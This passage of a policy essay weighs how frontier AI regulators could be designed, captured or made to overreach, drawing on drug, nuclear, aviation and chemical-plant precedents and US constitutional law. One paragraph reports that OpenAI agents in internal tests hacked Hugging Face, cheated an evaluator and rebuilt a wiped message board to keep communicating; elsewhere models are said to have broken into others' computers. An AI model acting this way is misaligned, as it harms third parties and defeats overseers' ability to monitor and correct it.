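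The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and each rule does have a defined subject. But the person who makes the rules would also receive the incident reports, keep the register of developers and license the verifiers.

Trahan's November revision would answer part of this criticism. An assistant secretary ranks below an Under Secretary, but the Senate would have to confirm this one, and the bill would create an office for that person to run. Senators could ask a nominee in public how likely a catastrophe must be to count as "imminent", and hold them to the answer. But confirmation can take several months. If the revised bill kept the 180-day deadline for rules, an acting official whom the Senate had never questioned might write most of them.

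A separate bill, from Representative Obernolte, would establish CAISI by statute. The Commerce Department set up the centre, so a Secretary could now merge or close it without a vote in Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bill in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Secretary appoint the director through an under secretary. It requires a director who "has the experience and is qualified" for the job, which would allow anyone the Secretary was willing to defend as qualified.

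### Testing institutes and the EU AI Office

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, began in late 2023 as government teams that test frontier models. Neither can fine or stop anyone, or force a company to hand over a model. CAISI belongs to NIST, and the British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Having no compulsory powers helps these institutes in some ways. A company's engineers can discuss a weakness more openly with an outside scientist who can't use the conversation to fine the company. A politician who wants to punish someone also has less use for an institute without that power. But a tester that depends on Aldergate's goodwill has reason to be gentle, because the company could respond to an embarrassing report by offering less time with its next model. This mild form of capture can occur without anyone being corrupt.

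Politicians can also control a testing institute. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. It could do this without changing the law because the centre had no statutory duty to publish and no independent head who could refuse.

The EU AI Office has the powers that the institutes lack, but it is less independent than its name suggests. It is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy and has no separate legal existence. Its staff evaluate models and prepare cases, but the Commission decides whether to order a recall or impose a fine. The Commission therefore tests models, makes rules and enforces them, while its political leaders also negotiate trade with the United States. They could go easy on an American developer to protect a trade deal, or treat one more harshly during a trade dispute.

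The scientific panel and the board of member states give the Commission an outside view, but neither can stop it from acting, so they do more to prevent inaction than overreach. The EU's courts are therefore the main check on a wrongful order.

### Budgets and staff

| Body | Money or staff |
| --- | --- |
| CAISI now | $15 million a year |
| CAISI under the June 2026 draft | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees |
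| FRONTIER Act office | No sum authorised; limited fees |
| AI Safety Review Office (2024 bill) | Up to 50 specially hired staff, plus at least eight on loan |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | More than 125 staff, covering the whole AI Act |

The two CAISI figures come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which calls the increase an order of magnitude, though it is closer to sevenfold. The higher figure is still small. Aldergate spends about $28 million a day on AI, so CAISI's current annual budget equals about 13 hours of that spending.

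If each expert costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a $15 million budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing, a large expense in testing models. A $100 million budget would pay for about 200 people and leave $40 million for everything else. Only a few companies would need close supervision, so 200 good people could probably do the job. Recruiting them would be harder than paying for them, because leading AI companies offer their best researchers several times the vice president's salary.

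CAISI has also been losing people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano and expresses doubt that the centre will work well in the near future, or that a new office would be an improvement. The second doubt is reasonable, because a new office would have to find a head and hire staff before it could start on its rules, with no money set aside for it. Congress could still appropriate funds separately, and the sponsors may have left this for later.

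### Which designs hold up against pressure

The officials in all four federal designs, including the Commerce Secretary, the head of the new office and the US Attorney General, answer to the president. Giving them different jobs protects a company from one official's mistake but not from a president's instruction. Senate confirmation helps keep out an obvious loyalist but does little once an official is in office.

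State attorneys general are the main exception. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defended their role in the June draft by arguing that it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act guards better against political favours than against political attacks. State attorneys general could still sue a developer that a friendly administration had spared, but they would have no part in emergency orders, so they could not protect a developer that a hostile administration was persecuting.

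Among the designs that also create a specialist office, New York's seems the best protected against both. Its office has steady funding, and an independently elected official decides whether to sue. The office also can't order a company to stop a model, which is the most dangerous power. If New York added an emergency power and gave it to the governor's appointee, the division of power between the appointee and the elected official would matter much less.

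In most of these designs, a weak regulator is a more immediate problem than a captured one, and critics of overreach should worry about it too. An office without its own experts has to rely on what others tell it. In June, the government acted on a warning that reportedly came from one of Anthropic's business partners, and outsiders still can't tell how well anyone checked it. A poorly staffed regulator may do nothing for years and then order a shutdown over a demonstration it doesn't understand. Cutting its budget would make both mistakes more likely.

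Regulatory capture is harder to prevent when nearly everyone with the right skills has worked for a frontier developer or hopes to. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but has no such rule for the Under Secretary who licenses them. Ordinary federal ethics law would stop the Under Secretary from working on a matter that affected their own shares, and would briefly restrict their lobbying after they left. It wouldn't stop them from approving a lenient verifier and joining that verifier's biggest client the next year. A two-year ban on taking such a job would prevent this, but it would also deter some good candidates.

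Borrowing staff from other agencies, as in the 2024 Senate bill, would help with more than one of these problems. A weapons scientist on loan from the Energy Department already has security clearance and a government salary, so the new office wouldn't have to outbid Aldergate for her. She would also have a job to return to, which the Commerce Secretary could not take away if her test results were unwelcome. But each agency would need to send more than the one person the bill required, and to choose people it would rather keep.

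## The argument that regulators overreach, tested on other industries

Borrowed scientists and steady funding can make an oversight body harder to misuse, but some critics think no design will work for long, because regulators in every industry eventually go wrong in the same ways. Their usual examples are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Supporters of AI regulation often propose these agencies as models, so the agencies' records are useful evidence for both sides.

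### The argument in five premises

The general argument combines claims from several writers, few of whom would accept all of it.

1. **Agencies expand their remit.** Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that officials hired to prevent AI catastrophes will look for other work if no catastrophes appear. He imagines parents replacing public schools with AI tutors, and teachers' unions pressing the state's AI regulator to act. The regulator already oversees the models behind the tutors, so it re-examines the companies' safety paperwork and perhaps sues. Grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.
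2. **Officials get blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits, so they grow too cautious.** Milton and Rose Friedman gave the classic version in *Free to Choose* (1980). An official who approves a deadly drug ends up in the newspapers, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. An essay in Law & Liberty applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a licensing agency would discount the benefits of the projects it prevented.
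3. **Large firms shape rules to exclude rivals.** Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson make this case in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Companies that help design the first rules gain if those rules raise their competitors' costs.
4. **Power over AI invites political abuse.** The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an AI version of the FDA would punish companies that politicians dislike. It considers the risk especially high because AI can produce expressive content.
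5. **A state that controls AI is itself a grave danger.** Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warns that a board licensing the best models could become the most powerful group in the world. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir, told the Hoover Institution in 2024 that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a global surveillance state.

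Critics draw different conclusions from these premises. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI but not model development. Thierer favors "soft law", such as voluntary codes, insurance and accreditation, according to Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators*. Others object to particular bills more than to regulators. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* criticized SB 1047 but praised the Commerce Department's work on safety standards. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed laws that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, and Ball later supported SB 53.

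Some of these writers have a stake in the outcome. Thiel invests in AI companies, and Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Their interests don't make the premises false, and most of the premises can be tested independently.

### Drug approval

The second premise is the easiest to test because economists can count new drugs. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman found little sign that the drugs no longer being introduced would mostly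 have been ineffective.

But other things changed in the 1960s too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation might account for a halving, which is still a large loss, and the rest of the decline had causes common to both countries.

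In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug approvals by letting the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, who would work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that later proved unsafe. The FDA had therefore probably been too slow, as the Friedmans said. But much of the remedy was extra funding, which suggests that some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from timid officials.

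The deadlines seem to have led to more safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. The estimate was very imprecise, ranging from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found a similar pattern among 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a serious safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a new prominent warning, and the rate was nearly twice as high for drugs approved close to a deadline.

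Some of the FDA's mistaken approvals did great harm. The painkiller Vioxx was on the market from 1999 to 2004, and Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The FDA can also be too strict about some diseases and too lenient about others, so the Friedmans' premise is right only about the first group. Under the agency's usual statistical standard, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do patients the least total harm, counting both bad drugs approved and good drugs rejected. The best threshold was about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments. For prostate cancer, it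 was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the FDA's own.

How far this applies to AI depends on how closely a model resembles a drug. As with drugs, a few companies do most of the expensive development and know more about their products than officials do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe how the two differ in *An FDA for AI?*. Anyone with a model's weights can change how it behaves, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule. Trials on many patients can show how often a known harm such as liver damage occurs, but some AI disasters have never happened, and nobody can assign them a probability. A failed drug left on the shelf is also fairly harmless, while an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it.

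Carpenter and Ezell also warn about follow-up after approval. Companies promised the FDA 85 further studies of drugs it approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises. An AI agency that approved a model on condition of later tests might have the same trouble, and by then the company would have replaced the model.

Delay would also cost more in AI, because a new drug can stay useful for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Suppose Aldergate's model is worth $20 billion a year to users, and a regulator took ten months to review it, the FDA's target for a standard application. Users would lose about $17 billion. If the main danger were a pandemic that would cause $10 trillion in harm, the review would have to cut the probability of that pandemic by about 0.17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Supporters and critics of licensing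 could easily disagree about whether it would, and there are no trial data to settle the matter.

Drugs also provide the best evidence for the third premise. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990), which again used British companies as a comparison, found that the stricter American rules devastated research at smaller firms and did much less damage to large ones. It also found that the large firms gained sales because they had fewer competitors, so they could benefit from the law without having written it.

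Thierer made a similar point in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, saying that small AI developers struggle with confusing and costly compliance duties. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on the largest companies, which favours smaller ones. Under drug law, a start-up must run the same trials as a giant. Requiring every frontier developer to get a licence before release would be much closer to drug approval, and Thomas's finding would then be a serious warning.

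### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors are the critics' favourite example of a technology that regulation made too expensive, but the timing fits that account only imperfectly. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, those begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967, excluding interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened only in 1975. Before that, the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted reactors. That dual role probably did not make it overcautious, though it had been tightening its rules too.

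The cost of building nuclear reactors fell over time in South Korea, which also regulates them, so regulation alone doesn't make reactors unaffordable. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly under fairly stable rules, whereas American builders often had to change a plant halfway through construction.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) broke American costs down in more detail. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as supervising workers, not from the reactor equipment. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the supervision was probably a response to regulation, so the study doesn't clear the NRC of blame, but it makes it hard to attribute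 most of the cost increase to the agency.

NuScale's small reactor is evidence for both sides of the argument. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application, and the NRC took about three and a half years to review the design. The NRC approved it, but NuScale's first project was cancelled in November 2023, after the expected price of the electricity had risen by about half.

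The length of the review should worry supporters of licensing more than any other part of this comparison. The money would matter much less to a frontier developer, since Aldergate spends $500 million on AI in about 18 days. But a review of three and a half years would last longer than several generations of models, and a foreign rival could keep releasing new ones in the meantime.

AI is easier to regulate than nuclear power in some ways and harder in others. A builder may have to tear out concrete to satisfy a new reactor rule, while Aldergate could add a new filter to its model in days. But engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor's pumps and valves will all fail together, because they know how often each one fails. AI companies have no such figures for a model that deceives its testers. AI is also harder to regulate because a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a stranger's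 computer.

Caution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut its reactors down and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that where prices rose more, people used less heating and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident. If hospitals come to depend on AI as households depend on power stations, a long AI shutdown could do similar harm.

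Congress has tried to correct the imbalance in the NRC's incentives through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which ordered the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A mission statement can't make officials willing to take risks, but it gives them some protection from criticism when they approve things.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

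Aviation is supporters' favourite comparison. According to an article in Lawfare, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft before it flies, while other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. Flying has become much safer under this system. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts the worldwide risk of death at one per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, compared with one per 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so regulation accounts for only part of the improvement.

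This system failed with the 737 MAX, in the opposite way from what the second premise predicts. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA first let Boeing approve 28 of 87 certification plans for the new aircraft, and that by late 2016 Boeing was approving 79 of 91. The aircraft had a program that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered the program in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

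The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the result. In a Boeing survey of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent reported undue pressure.

The FAA was also slow to act once it knew of the danger. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft wasn't fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded it before the United States did. The FAA then kept it grounded for 20 months.

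So blame may make officials cautious mainly after a disaster, when the public is watching. Before a disaster, the regulated company is often the only party paying close attention, and it wants quick approval. The third premise is half right here. Boeing had too much influence over its regulator, but it used it to get its aircraft approved quickly, not to keep Airbus out. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus already had a competing aircraft.

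This is a warning more about the private checkers in the FRONTIER Act, called independent verification organizations, than about government inspectors. These organizations would be outside firms, unlike Boeing's own staff, but they would still depend on the companies they check.

Aviation is a weaker guide to what an AI regulator could achieve. The FAA has decades of flight data, and crash investigators can usually recover the wreckage and find the cause. A flaw that survives certification can kill hundreds of people before someone notices, but the harm is limited. The AI laws address accidents that might be much larger, and a regulator might not be able to learn from a series of them.

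### Chemical plants and the growth of agencies

If the first premise is right, a safety agency with little to do will find more to do. A federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists did almost the reverse. It began in 2007 and covered sites that held dangerous amounts of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security initially classed about 7,000 sites as high-risk. By 2023, the number had fallen to about 3,200, partly because companies had got rid of dangerous chemicals or reduced their stocks.

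Frontier AI laws could copy the way this law limited the department's discretion. Companies wrote their own security plans, and officials could reject a plan that fell short of the standards but couldn't insist on a particular measure, such as a certain kind of fence. The department's weakness turned out to be a bigger problem than overreach. In 2013, six years after the program started, the Government Accountability Office estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plans it already had.

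Congress had given the programme an expiry date and renewed it several times. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Inspections stopped, and so did checks of employees' names against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Attacks on chemical plants are too rare for their number to show whether the programme was worth its cost. A frontier AI regulator that prevented a catastrophe would also have trouble proving that it had done so.

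The government still held the companies' security plans at the time of the 2024 breach, about six months after the lapse. An AI law with an expiry date should also specify what happens to the secrets that officials have collected.

One programme can't refute a general tendency, and other agencies have tried to expand. In 1996, the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes after long saying it had none. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted that authority in 2009. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in each emergency and then shrink, but not to their old size.

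Some supporters of AI regulation also expect it to grow. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lays out a path from companies notifying the government of large training runs to officials approving those runs in advance. He writes that the existing structures will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Belfield expects much the same growth as Ball, but he welcomes it.

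California's case fits neither the chemical programme nor Ball's story very well. State power over AI has grown, and the administration wants it to grow more. The pressure for this came from models that had broken into other organisations' computers, not from idle officials looking for work, and California had no specialist AI regulator. State power may still grow too far after a real failure, but growth alone doesn't amount to overreach.

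Ball's mechanism also works only if the law is vague enough. His imaginary regulator could question a company's safety paperwork because SB 1047 required reasonable assurance, and could change which modified models the bill covered. Under SB 53, an official who wanted to protect teachers' jobs would have to connect an AI tutor to a catastrophic risk. R Street's description of an AI agency as a "shadow legislator" has a similar weakness, since it assumes an agency in charge of every use of AI. An agency confined to catastrophic risk would have a far narrower remit, as long as legislators kept it that way.

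### Political pressure on approvals

The FDA has clearly faced political interference, though not of the kind Cato mainly fears. In December 2011, the agency was ready to let people of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled it, less than a year before a presidential election. In 2013, a federal judge called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. She had interfered because the product was politically controversial, and there was no sign that she wanted to hurt the company that made it.

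The better evidence on whether a government would use its powers to punish a company comes from AI itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced one court finding of retaliation, while the motive for the June 2026 order remains uncertain. An approval power would add to the danger. In Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug approval, drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because most of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. A frontier developer releases new models more often than a drug company releases new drugs, so an official with a veto would have frequent chances to reward or punish it. The company would know this when deciding whether to criticise the government.

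Unlike painkillers, AI models answer questions about politics. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, fears that officials who start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons might later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would give them no basis for asking that, but a broadly worded power to approve "safe" models might. Officials could also ask informally.

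But the government has leverage even without an AI safety law, as the June order showed. In discussing the Pentagon dispute, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast noted that the government also controls permits for new power generation, which data centres need. Huddleston and DeHaven say in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that the greatest risk is government gaining the power to pick winners in AI, but it already has a good deal of that power. The fourth premise is therefore a strong reason to limit how officials use any power over AI, but a weaker one to oppose a statute that sets some of those limits.

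### Whether control of AI needs mass surveillance

Thiel's version of the fifth premise is partly theological. He has lectured on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. In his account, the Antichrist comes to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". Thiel calls the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He returned to the subject on 13 July 2026 in an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", according to the National Catholic Reporter.

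Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He adds that the theory prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with someone who considers its author an agent of evil. The second criticism is better, because Thiel's interests might explain why he holds the view but don't make it wrong.

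Thiel has a serious argument that doesn't depend on the theology. If one person with a computer could build an AI system that destroys civilisation, a government determined to prevent it would have to watch everyone with a computer. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that this would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". People would normally refuse to live like that, but might agree if they were frightened enough. He accepts that the technologies are dangerous and says people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but more about world government because hardly anyone worries about it.

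Howard reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds. Since nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, regulators will let the public use only a restricted version, like a chatbot. The few people with full access will then have an enormous advantage, and everyone else will want to steal the model or train their own. Enough people could train one by linking their gaming graphics processors over the internet, so enforcement would eventually have to extend to personal computers.

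Belfield disagrees about the facts. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers, so in his view governments need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training changed this.

Both could be right at different times. Belfield's description is much closer to the truth now, and none of the enacted AI laws involves monitoring private citizens' computers. But training gets cheaper every year. If an ability that is dangerous in 2026 is still dangerous when a small group can train a model that has it at home, governments will have to choose between surveillance and living with the risk. Howard suggests making that choice easier by protecting the things an attacker would need. Securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, he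 says, but far less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

Later events have weakened another part of Howard's case, his 2023 argument that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents also cheated an evaluator, and that after OpenAI wiped a message board they used to communicate, they built another within days of the tests restarting. Howard could say that testing an agent is a kind of use, but a law that applied only to products on sale would still not have covered these tests.

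In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will bring frontier AI under national-security control whatever anyone argues, because the risks are real and states are powerful. He worries that intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees could end up with that control, and he would divide it among several institutions. Dividing it addresses the fifth premise better than leaving it to the executive.

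### Private power, later laws and narrow statutes

Supporters' main reply to the overreach argument is that somebody will exercise power over AI anyway, and company executives are even less accountable than officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while there is still time. By that definition, they argue, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but have very little control over the leading companies. The heads of several of these companies said in September 2026 that progress was too fast, but none of them can slow the others down.

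This reply makes a persuasive case for an outside check, but it somewhat overstates how helpless governments are. The Commerce Department had stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours, and the European Commission has had the power to order a recall since August. The reply also doesn't show that officials need wide discretion. As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish which named person can stop a model and whether anyone has ever tested that power. Companies could do this without any law.

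A second reply is that rejecting modest rules now will lead to harsh ones after a disaster. A reader who commented on Ball's essay shared his fears but expected a law written in a moral panic to be broader and worse. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives examples of governments acting after the damage. Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it passed its main financial reforms after the 2008 crash. Similarly, a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Congress required safety testing for drugs the next year.

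Disasters have produced laws, as the argument predicts, but the history doesn't quite support its prediction that those laws are bad. Few people now want to abolish safety testing for medicines or go back to the air traffic control of 1956. Japan's reactor shutdown is a better example of a harmful reaction, as is the June order, at least in its methods. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the government seems to have been caught by surprise and had to improvise a heavy-handed response, even if the threat was real.

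A modest law also may not prevent a harsher one. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when California's administration recommended emergency shutdowns. A modest law may still give officials better information and a procedure to follow in the next emergency, but that is a smaller benefit than preventing stricter rules.

The third reply is that much of the evidence from drugs and reactors concerns the power to approve a product before its release, which the enacted American AI laws don't grant. This includes the FDA evidence that critics cite against SB 53. No official in California, New York or Illinois needs to approve a frontier model before its release, so an overcautious official can't cause a ten-month delay by withholding approval.

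The comparison is fairer when applied to approval before release, which the Senate negotiators' blocking power could become. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) wants governments to seriously consider such a system, but only after developing the tests and institutions it would need. The FDA's record suggests that before any such system begins, its agency should have enough reviewers to meet its deadlines and be required to count the users who lose by waiting, as patients do with drugs.

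## Limits set by constitutional and administrative law

Even a well-staffed licensing agency would have to survive legal challenges. The US Constitution and the general statutes on federal agencies limit how much power Congress can give officials and how officials can use it against a company. The constitutional rules on free speech, searches and due process also bind the states. The limits on delegating power, protecting officials from dismissal and imposing fines without a jury apply only to the federal government, so California could create a kind of regulator that Congress could not.

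### How much Congress can leave to officials

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to make law. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States*, a 1928 case about customs duties, Congress has only had to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a statute for leaving federal officials too much choice since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to tighten the test and upheld a law under which the Federal Communications Commission sets charges that pay for subsidised phone and internet service.

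The FRONTIER Act's rules on frameworks would almost certainly survive a nondelegation challenge. The bill lists nine matters that the rules must cover and loosely defines adequate mitigation. The Supreme Court has upheld laws with less guidance, including some that told an agency little more than to act in the public interest.

The bill's private verifiers (IVOs) are a harder case, because courts are more suspicious when Congress gives public power to a private body. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated the figures, but the Court allowed this because the Commission made the decision. IVOs would likewise assess and recommend while officials kept the power to act. If Congress made an IVO's recommendations binding without review by the Under Secretary, that part of the law would be much easier to challenge.

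The major questions doctrine is a stronger limit. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old clause of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Mark and Scher conclude that a federal system for approving AI models would therefore need a new statute.

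Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act grants the emergency power explicitly, so the doctrine would hardly affect it. The doctrine would constrain an Under Secretary more if they stretched a vaguer clause. For example, if they used the bill's passage on licensing IVOs to order Aldergate to rebuild its safeguards, a judge would want to know why Congress had put such a large power over developers there. As long as somebody sues, the doctrine is therefore a fairly good protection against the gradual growth of power that critics fear.

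*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) has a similar effect on smaller questions. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If the Under Secretary defined "loss of control" to include an agent that deletes the wrong folder, a court could reject that definition even if it was reasonable.

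But *Loper Bright* still allows discretion that Congress grants on purpose. The opinion gives "appropriate" as a word that signals such discretion, and the provision that lets the Under Secretary update the rules uses that word. Judges also still defer to agencies' scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court told them to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Secretary of Commerce therefore couldn't give "imminent" an odd meaning, but judges would probably accept a high estimate from the Secretary of the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. Competent experts disagree most about that estimate, so *Loper Bright* limits emergency orders less than it might seem to.

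### Who can dismiss the regulator

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and an agency uses that power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court. The Court concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who run such an agency.

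A federal AI commission would do at least one of those things, so Congress probably can't protect its members from being fired. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld that protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

The Court left open whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior, from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be one. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Court found that members of a health panel were inferior officers largely because the Health Secretary could dismiss them at will and review their decisions. If the Commerce Secretary couldn't dismiss the Under Secretary, a court might decide that the Under Secretary was not an inferior officer and needed a presidential appointment and Senate consent.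 Trahan's November version would provide both.

Congress can still use procedural rules to make an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance and supermajority votes. If a five-member board needed four votes to keep a model offline, a president who fired a dissenting member would still need a fourth vote, and the Senate would have to confirm any replacement. The rule could keep the board from acting in a real emergency.

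### Disclosure as compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might use.

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
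- The *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from 1985, covers factual and uncontroversial statements about a product or service. Most disclosure laws pass it.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial subject. Lower courts have extended that reasoning beyond politics. For example, they have rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

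The first big test for AI involves a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he chose the *Central Hudson* test. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually but had not shown that it was likely to. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

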